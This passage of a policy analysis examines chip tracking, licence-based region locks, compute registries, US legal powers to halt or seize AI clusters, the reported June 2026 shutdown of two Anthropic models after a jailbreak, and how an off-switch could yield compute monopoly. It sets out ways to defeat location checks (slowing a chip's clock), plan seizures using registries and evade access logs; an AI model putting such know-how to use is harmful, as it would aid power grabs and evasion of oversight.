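In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill in the House, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been far more confident in private. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this," but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told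 Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarizes the interview.

Foster supports the bill and is describing private conversations, so the account alone would be weak evidence. But less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia made a location tool compulsory for a whole class of customers, which makes the account more believable. The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop."

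The two sides may partly be talking about different tasks. Locating chips is fairly easy when their owner installs the software and wants the check to succeed. Catching a smuggler who copies keys or unplugs machines is much harder, and Nvidia has not shown that it can. When Fleet Intelligence launched, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Trade associations also want proof that tracking works at a global scale. The Center for AI Safety replies that nobody can supply such proof while the industry opposes deployment.

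### From tracking to locking

The tracking software that the Center for AI Safety describes could not slow or stop a chip, so a smuggled chip would keep working normally. Foster wants to go further. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Newsroom America does not report whether the chips would check those licences. If they did, the authorizer could easily add a condition on the chip's location.

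The result would be a region lock. When the chip requests a new operating licence, the authorizer sends a challenge, times the reply and signs the licence only if the reply arrives quickly enough. A chip moved out of range gets no new licence and stops when it has used up its remaining allowance. Nvidia could probably add such a lock to chips already in use, since Petrie's firmware design includes the licence check and the location test needs only software.

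The chip could also do the timing itself. In this version, its firmware contains the public keys of the approved servers and a time limit, such as 5 milliseconds. The chip sends out a new random number, starts a counter and waits for a server to sign and return it. If a valid reply arrives in time, the chip renews its own allowance. The server can sign every number it receives without identifying the chip that sent it, so nobody needs a list of owners.

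A chip that does its own timing needs a clock its owner cannot slow down. A chip in Shenzhen that waited 26 milliseconds for a reply from Singapore would pass the 5-millisecond test if its counter ran at a sixth of the proper speed. This problem does not arise when the authorizer does the timing with its own clock.

The two versions also give their operators different powers. An authorizer that times the replies can identify the chip making each request, so it can refuse a single customer and blame distance or a slow network. The operator of a server that signs every number cannot single out one customer as easily, but could stop all the chips in a region by switching off the servers there. Whoever signs the firmware could do the same by removing those servers from the approved list.

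Errors do much more harm once a lock depends on the location check. If a tracking system wrongly reports that a chip has moved, someone makes a phone call, but if the same error persists long enough in a system with a lock, the chip stops working. Errors would also tend to affect a whole site at once. If a damaged cable forced messages onto a route 500 km longer in each direction, every reply would take an extra 5 milliseconds and every chip at the site would fail a 5-millisecond test.

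A region lock would make it pointless to steal chips and take them abroad, unless the thieves could defeat the lock. It would offer little protection against seizure on the spot. If soldiers occupied a data centre, the chips would still be in their approved region and would keep working for them unless someone turned off the approved servers or refused new licences. The lock could also stop an owner from moving a cluster abroad and using it there to keep it from a hostile government, because the chips would not run without the approval of whoever controlled the lock.

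## Registries of large clusters and how a list helps a seizure

A compute registry would cover all the large clusters in a country, or in the world, whereas a location check gives the rough position of one chip. The registry would not let its keeper stop or use any chip, but it could help someone take clusters over, since they would have to find them first.

### What an entry would contain

A useful entry would list the cluster's owner, address, power source and main customers, the number and type of chips, and the speed of the network between them. The network speed determines whether the chips can work together on one large task. The customers matter because the owner is often not the user. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon owns the cluster and Anthropic uses it.

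The owner would normally do the reporting, but other companies have records that can be used to check it. The chip maker knows how many chips it shipped and to whom, the power company knows how much electricity the site draws, and a cloud company's bills show who rented what. If an owner reports 30,000 chips and the maker's invoices show 50,000, someone has to explain the difference.

The chipmaker's figures may need checking too. Jensen Huang told Bloomberg earlier in 2026 that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting them to China. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him at a December hearing on whether he had.

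### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

The United States came close to having a cluster registry. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023).

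Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so about 100,000 of these chips would reach the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify which arithmetic to use.

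The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform that many at its theoretical top speed, and perhaps a month in practice.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, sent a compulsory survey to known developers of powerful models in January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notices (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report the clusters they had acquired and any they planned to acquire in the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. The requirement would also cover the foreign branches of American companies.

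The proposal raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s and no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre. A company could still have avoided reporting by connecting two groups of 60,000 chips with a slower link, though this would have hampered any job that needed both. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The world's largest site was close to the cluster threshold at the time, and by May 2026 the largest was several times above it.

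BIS justified the rule on grounds of national defence. It wrote that the government "must be ready to take actions that ensure" American companies' most capable models are available to the defence industry. It suggested mild actions, such as encouraging the development of particular models, but one purpose of the registry was still to help the government make use of private companies' AI.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it, although it planned to receive the first notices by email. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the proposal, forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This would help keep the information from a company's competitors but would do little to limit the president's use of it.

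President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could demand the same reports again, as long as Congress keeps the 1950 act in force. Ansari concludes that the order showed that such reporting was administratively workable, but that nobody had tested how accurate it would be if companies tried to cheat.

### Checking who rents the chips

A registry of owners would not show who was using rented chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do. Ansari explains that under their scheme, the cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

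Executive Order 14110 applied part of this idea to foreign customers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The companies' foreign resellers would have to verify each foreign customer's identity and keep records of the customer's name, address, means of payment and the IP addresses used to log in.

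Customers can get around such checks by spreading their work over several cloud companies, none of which sees the total. Catching them would require the companies to pool their records, perhaps in a central registry.

These records would help more with denying a developer computing power than with seizing the hardware. An official who wants to cut off one AI developer could see which cloud companies it uses and order them to close its accounts. The records could also help someone capture a trained model, because they would show which data centres the developer was renting and therefore where copies of the model might be.

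California considered a similar duty in SB 1047, a bill that failed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, it would have required identity checks on customers who rented very large amounts of compute. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers.

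### Registers proposed in 2026

Several bills now before Congress would let the government collect some of the same information. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce record the location and current user of every exported AI chip. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have created a public federal register of large AI developers, though not of their clusters, and required them to disclose their owners.

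The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let a federal AI centre hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models," Hashim and colleagues report. Compute is the easiest of these inputs to measure, and a regulator would have to know how much each company had in order to limit it.

The proposal closest to a public list of clusters is an environmental bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Democrats introduced in both houses in June. The bill would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report its environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. The agency would publish the reports without confidential commercial information. Operators could be fined if their reports were more than six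 months late, though the bill does not set the amount.

The environmental bill's 50-megawatt threshold corresponds to about 40,000 H100 chips at the power use of a typical large cluster in 2024, well below the roughly 100,000 at which Executive Order 14110 applied. The bill could therefore make more sites public than officials would have learned about in confidence under the order. The bill's chances in the House should improve in January, when Democrats take control.

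### Registries for a treaty or a halt

A treaty would need a more thorough registry than a domestic reporting law, because governments might help their own companies cheat. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose registering data centres, AI chips with and without flexHEG processors, chip factories and some of the machines inside those factories. Inspectors would make random checks on each of these. At a data centre, for example, they would look for unregistered clusters and check that the registered owner still controlled the chips.

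Aarne and Petrie argue that flexHEG chips need a registry even though they are supposed to enforce rules by themselves. Early enclosures will not be tamper-proof, so inspectors have to know where the chips are to check for damage. If someone breaks the rules, other governments also need to know whose chips were involved before they can retaliate. Older chips without the flexHEG processor could go into a secret cluster unless someone kept track of them. A registry would become unnecessary only if the enclosures were perfect, the processor could block every violation and ordinary chips no longer posed a threat.

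Aarne and Petrie suggest filling the registry with a census based on chip makers' sales records and any existing government lists. They expect it to find nearly all the chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority. They accept that nobody could rule out a secret government data centre, since a government can pressure its companies to falsify their records.

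Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered chips instead of examining every one. Suppose an owner has secretly removed 500 chips from a registered cluster of 50,000, or 1%. The chance that a sample includes none of the missing chips is 0.99 raised to the power of the sample size. Checking 100 chips gives a 63% chance of finding at least one missing, and checking 300 gives 95%. The owner might claim that a missing chip had broken, so Aarne and Petrie want owners to discard failed flexHEG devices in a way that others can verify, such as sending them to a trusted facility for destruction.

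Inspecting chips at registered sites does not reveal unregistered clusters. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for these by searching satellite images for unexplained new buildings and watching factories that could be converted. Ansari adds electricity records and infrared cameras, which can detect a data centre's heat. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a large weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

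In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They argue that authorities must locate AI hardware before they can inspect it or shut it down, and that international tracking should begin soon because it will only get harder. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or to regular inspections, but they think chips that securely report their own location are far from ready.

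Barnett and colleagues also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of secure, registered data centres, which would make tracking and control simpler. Concentrating the chips this way would help a seizure much more than a list would, because there would be fewer places to capture. They count extreme concentration of power among the dangers a halt should prevent, and they acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more intrusion and might not work.

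### What a list changes for someone planning a seizure

Imagine a country with 60 data centres big enough to house an AI cluster. Twelve of them hold 80% of its AI chips in equal shares, and the rest mostly store files and run websites. A planner who cannot tell them apart and takes 12 at random will get 20% of the chips on average. To be sure of getting 80%, the planner would have to take nearly all 60. If it takes 200 people to occupy a site, a registry that identifies the 12 reduces the force required from nearly 12,000 people to 2,400.

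Epoch AI has already located almost half of the world's AI compute from public sources, and a government can also ask power companies about their contracts. A registry would therefore add little to what someone planning a seizure could learn about where the largest sites are, but it would add more about smaller sites and about what is inside the buildings.

| Entry | What outsiders can often find out | What a registry adds |
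|---|---|---|
| Site | Large, purpose-built data centres | Smaller sites and clusters in shared buildings |
| Chips | An estimate based on power and cooling | The number and type |
| Network | Very little | Whether the chips can work on one large task |
| Power supply | Power lines, substations and some contracts | Which supply to protect or cut off |
| Owner | The company behind a well-known site | The legal entity that must receive an order |
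| Customers | Deals the companies have announced | Whose models and services run there |

Washington already knows where to find the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, so a registry would matter more for the rest, much of which belongs to smaller cloud companies and foreign owners. If a government took over the big companies' clusters, its opponents would probably turn to these other owners for compute, so a complete list would also show the government where they might go.

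The larger advantage of a registry may be secrecy. A government without one could demand the same facts from companies, but the sudden questions would alert them. They could go to court, tell the press or erase their models before officials arrived. If companies already report every quarter, officials can prepare without asking anything unusual. Notices of plans for the next six months, as in the BIS proposal, would also let officials wait until a large delivery of chips had been installed. BIS meant to ask developers who possessed their trained models and how they protected them, which covers much of what officials would want to know before a seizure.

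A registry can also make it harder for owners to move their chips out of reach. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if chips need operating licences, a treaty could require the authorities to disable any chip found away from its registered site. That would deter smuggling, and would also keep the chips where someone planning a seizure expected to find them.

Foreign governments would want the list too. In one plan that Barnett and colleagues assess, states would deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A stolen registry would help a state choose targets, and destroying a cluster is easier than capturing one and keeping it running.

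People trying to prevent a seizure could also use a registry. If legislators or journalists could see the entries, they might notice a government agency quietly acquiring clusters, or one company buying up its rivals' capacity. If the registry is confidential, only officials can check for this, and they may be involved in the seizure themselves.

### Making the list less useful for a seizure

A registry could give cluster sizes in broad bands, such as 25,000 to 100,000 chips and 100,000 to 400,000. This is enough to show which legal duties apply to an owner. Bands would hide little about a large, purpose-built site, because Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, while the top of each band is four times the bottom. Bands would better protect clusters in shared buildings, where outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the power goes to AI.

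A government could also split the list between two bodies. A regulator could hold the owners' names and cluster sizes under code numbers, while a separate inspectorate held the code numbers and addresses. The regulator could still apply its thresholds and the inspectors could still visit, but someone planning a seizure would need both halves to find the biggest clusters. If both bodies answer to the same president, though, one order may be enough to combine the halves.

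The split would be stronger under a treaty, where each country could keep its own addresses and release one only when the international body chose that site for inspection. Even so, the inspectors would gradually learn the list. If they visited 12 randomly chosen sites out of 60 each year, they would have learned roughly two-thirds of the addresses after five years.

The registry could also log every time someone opened an entry. A planner who looked up the 12 largest clusters in one afternoon would be easy to spot, provided that the planner could not alter the log and that someone outside the planner's chain of command read it. An official with routine access could avoid suspicion by looking up one site a week. Someone who copied the whole registry at once might be caught, but the copy would still be useful, because most of the locations would remain correct even though the chip counts would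 soon be out of date.

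## Who can order these mechanisms to be used

A government that can lawfully tell a company when to sign operating licences for chips controls whether those chips can run, even if the company holds the signing key. Similarly, a government that can order a cloud company to close accounts controls access to its computers. American officials already have several legal ways to give such orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them to take two AI models offline worldwide, without any special hardware.

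### The June 2026 letter

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could evaluate advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what happened ten days later. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak") of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and about a day after the discovery, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

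The letter, which arrived on 12 June, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even a foreigner living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

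The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

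Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to a new letter, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported, the company promised to look for and address security problems, help write standards for later models, and report any malicious activity it found to the government.

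The first letter only denied capability, since the government gained no use of the models or the chips running them. The annex went somewhat further by letting officials decide, for four days, which organizations could use a private company's most capable system. Officials could have removed any organization without giving a reason.

### How far export law reaches

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but that this one was broader than any before it.

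The legal basis was weak in places. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

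Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But engineers can also work out much of a program's source code from the finished version, and the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Chips are an easier case, because they are physical goods that Commerce already controls. It could approve a sale abroad on condition that the maker stop renewing the chips' operating licences when Commerce orders it to. For chips already abroad, it could claim that sending a signed licence or firmware update is an export, though no court has decided whether a short signed file counts. The rules also forbid companies from servicing goods they know were exported illegally, and signing a licence for a smuggled chip probably counts as servicing it.

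Export law gives the government much less power over a chip in Ohio that an American company uses for American customers. But an order about foreign users can still cut off everyone's access if the company can't separate those users from the rest.

A company that challenges such an order in court generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual law on court review of agencies. The act has no expiry date, and the June letter applied "until further notice."

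### Emergency, production and communications powers

Presidents have other powers that reach different parts of the system. The table compares them with export controls.

| Power | What triggers it | What the government can do | Who reviews it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Commerce decides that security or foreign policy requires a control | Forbid exports without a licence | Courts, on limited grounds | When Commerce withdraws the control |
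| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | Freeze property or ban transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Courts; Congress can end the emergency by law | After a year, unless the president renews it |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president or a delegate finds an order necessary for national defence | Put government orders first, direct the supply of goods and services, demand information | Courts | When the act expires, unless Congress extends it |
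| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | The president proclaims a war or threat of war | Close or take over wire communication facilities | Courts, including over payment | At most six months after the war or threat ends |

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president could freeze a foreign-owned cluster in Texas, and nobody could then lawfully use or sell it without the Treasury's permission. Freezing does not transfer ownership. The president can confiscate foreign property under the act only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from those who took part. A cluster with purely American owners and customers should fall outside the act. The act also exempts "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review notes that this exemption might cover an AI model and its answers, but it would be hard to apply to a chip.

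The Defense Production Act comes closer to seizure. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, all rented out, and the Pentagon places a priority order for 60,000. If the act covers computing time, which no court seems to have decided, the company must serve the Pentagon first and its other customers must share the remaining 40,000. The government pays for what it uses, and the act shields the company from customers who sue over broken contracts. The company's engineers keep the machines running, so the government doesn't have to run them itself, which is the main practical difficulty of occupying a data centre.

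The 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Narrower laws still let the president take over a factory that refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote those laws for plants that produce goods, so the government would have to persuade a judge that a data centre qualifies.

Section 706 lets the government use or close the facilities it takes over. It clearly covers the cables and exchanges that carry internet traffic, and a government lawyer might argue that it covers data centres too. Even if it doesn't, the government could still use it to deny computing if chips needed operating licences. Closing a site's network link would block its licence renewal requests, and its chips would stop over the following days unless the owner had another route to the authorizer. In any national emergency, the president can use similar powers over radio,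 which could include a satellite backup link.

A key holder who refuses to sign may be the hardest person to command. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. No higher court settled whether the government could force a company to use its signing key. Ordering a company to stop signing is simpler, so a government could more easily shut down chips by letting a licence expire than by using a switch that needs a signed "off" command.

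### The steel seizure case

The main precedent against seizure without a statute concerns steel mills. On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills to keep them supplying steel for the Korean War. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to continue running the mills, now on the government's behalf.

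The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Two statutes did allow some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

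In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, weakest when the president acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has not made its wishes clear. A president who sent troops to occupy AI data centres without a statute authorizing it would be in a weak legal position, particularly since Congress let the general requisition power lapse in 1953.

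*Youngstown* offers less protection against denial, because officials can usually point to a statute and argue about its scope. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court allowed the president to move frozen Iranian assets under IEEPA because Congress had authorized it. A challenger to an AI order might instead use the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser calls the doctrine central to the Court's February 2026 ruling against tariffs the administration imposed under emergency powers.

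The government held the mills for much of the 55 days before the ruling and could then return them. In the same amount of time, officials occupying a data centre could copy the AI models stored there. A judge could order them to return the building and delete the copies, but nobody could be certain that they had deleted every copy.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a law written for AI. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have let officials suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Hashim and colleagues compare Trahan's revised version with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and three House members' discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

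| Proposal | Power to block a model | Who tests models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary can block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and can issue emergency halting orders | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release | Independent organizations |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent organizations |

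Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The internal tests matter because a developer could gain a great deal of power from a model it never sells. The act would also put officials inside the companies, where they could learn much of what a registry would leave out. Most of the act would take 18 months to come into force, but the Secretary's power to order an emergency halt to a company's work would begin almost immediately.

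Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The draft would also make an arbitrary order harder to issue. The two effects are difficult to separate, because the time a court takes to test the government's evidence delays an order against a dangerous project as much as one against a harmless project.

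The three proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would give the government power to deny models but not to take over the clusters that run them. A halting order could still lead to seizure in practice if officials demanded something in return for lifting it.

### China and the European Union

Chinese officials have broader powers and face less outside review. Under the National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities after the national legislature's standing committee decides on mobilization. It must return what it can and pay compensation. The government can also restrict network communications in an area to deal with a major security incident. The National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist intelligence work. Chinese courts do not hear administrative lawsuits against acts of state in defence or foreign affairs,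 so a company could dispute the amount of compensation more easily than the decision to take its machines.

In the European Union, the power to block models is separate from the power to take property. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. In a declared semiconductor crisis, the Commission can also make certain subsidized chip factories put essential orders first.

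The power to requisition belongs mostly to national governments, but a government that takes control of one part of a supply chain may still depend on another government for the next part. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to gain the power to block or reverse major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The factories kept working and the owner kept its shares. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left carmakers short of parts, and Karremans suspended the order in November.

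### Pressure without an order

A government may not need to issue an order if companies expect one. On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's first letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

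The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the other. It does not claim this has happened, but if officials settle the terms in private conversations, outsiders will have trouble finding out whether it has.

Chipmakers are exposed to informal government pressure because they need export licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. An official who wanted a chipmaker to add an off-switch, or to stop signing chip licences for one customer, could hint that refusing would delay the company's next export application. The company could then describe the change as its own decision.

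Cloud companies can act even faster, since they already hold the machines. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, soon after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted the company. Amazon denied acting because of a government inquiry and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Amazon is now a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, and Amazon's complaint apparently led to the June letter. A developer in that position depends on a supplier that can both influence officials and be influenced by them.

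In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. A developer cut off by its cloud company could rely on that ruling if the government was retaliating against the developer's views. But the developer would have to show that officials caused the decision, and the cloud company would have little reason to admit that they did.

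### Court review, deadlines and compensation

A court can't do much about a short shutdown after it has happened. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had no statutory authority for its letter, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick to tell them by 26 June what evidence he had, whether he had skipped a required public notice process and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

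Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a full case can take months and that the result may be uncertain. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Anthropic sued in March, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished it for criticism, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington later found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

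Expiry dates on orders can help when courts are slow. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, after which officials could issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless they supported it with independent evidence and a written decision within 30 days. A deadline is much weaker if the official who issued the order can extend it, as presidents have done every year since 1979 with the national emergency over Iran.

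A law that only limited how long an order could last would not protect an owner whose chips need operating licences, because officials can stop those chips without issuing an order. The law would also have to require the authorizer to keep signing licences unless a judge had approved a refusal.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, which restrains seizure more than denial. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover losses at a mine it had seized and operated during the Second World War to prevent a strike. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court awarded nothing to the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered to close during the same war, because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them.

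If a court applied the same distinction to AI chips, a government that took control of 100,000 of them would owe about $1.75 billion a year, assuming a fair rent of $2 an hour per chip, but it might owe nothing for ordering their owner to leave them idle.

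## Cutting off rivals' computing as a route to monopoly

A company or country that can shut down rivals' chips can increase its share of the computing power still running without adding any chips. If it has a partial lead, it could become dominant by keeping its own chips on and shutting down enough of everyone else's.

### How a shutdown changes the shares

Let s be the controller's share of all running AI compute, and c the fraction of rivals' chips that its off-switch reaches. Rivals begin with 1 − s and keep (1 − c)(1 − s) after the shutdown. The controller still has s, so its new share is:

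s / (s + (1 − c)(1 − s))

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the controller has 20 of them. If its switch stops half of the other 80, 60 units are still running and the controller has a third of them. If the switch stops 90%, rivals keep 8 units and the controller's share rises to 71%.

| Controller's share before | After stopping 50% of rivals' chips | After stopping 90% | After stopping 99% |
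|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% | 99% |

Each tenfold cut in the number of rival chips still running multiplies the controller's advantage by ten. Raising the share of rival chips shut down from 90% to 99% therefore increases that advantage by the same factor as raising it from zero to 90%.

Shutting down rivals' chips takes most of the world's computing out of use. If a controller with 20 of the world's 100 units stops 90% of the rest, only 28 units are still running, and the controller can do no more work than before. If it had seized the same chips and managed to run them, it would have 92 units.

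The formula also treats all rivals as one. Suppose the 8 surviving units belong to a single company whose chips the switch can't disable. The controller has 2.5 times as much compute as that company both before and after the shutdown, while the company's share rises from 8% to 29%. Google, with its TPUs, could be in this position if someone shut down Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers could too, to the extent that they use Huawei's chips.

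### What a monopolist would need besides a switch

The controller has to exempt its own chips. This is easy with operating licences if the controller holds the signing key or can command whoever does, because it can keep signing licences for its own chips and stop signing them for everyone else's.

An actor that cuts off its rivals' computing also needs time to turn its advantage into a lasting one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast, if their AI systems are equally capable. The gain is smaller than the difference in compute because researchers can't split all of their work into parallel experiments. In this example, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

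If the same relationship held for a large cut, a developer that lost 90% of its chips would work at about a third of its former speed. In six months it would make two months' progress, so the controller would gain about four months on it. A one-week shutdown would gain the controller a few days.

Rivals would use the same months to replace the computing they had lost. If they added 8 units of chips without off-switches every three months, they would have 32 units after nine months, and the controller's share would fall from 71% to 38% unless the controller also expanded.

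Retaliation could end the advantage sooner. In autumn 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China soon announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. A country whose data centres had been shut down would have stronger reasons to retaliate than China did, and might try to sabotage the controller's clusters. Petrie and colleagues warn that rivals might even take military action to prevent one state from gaining a huge lead in AI.

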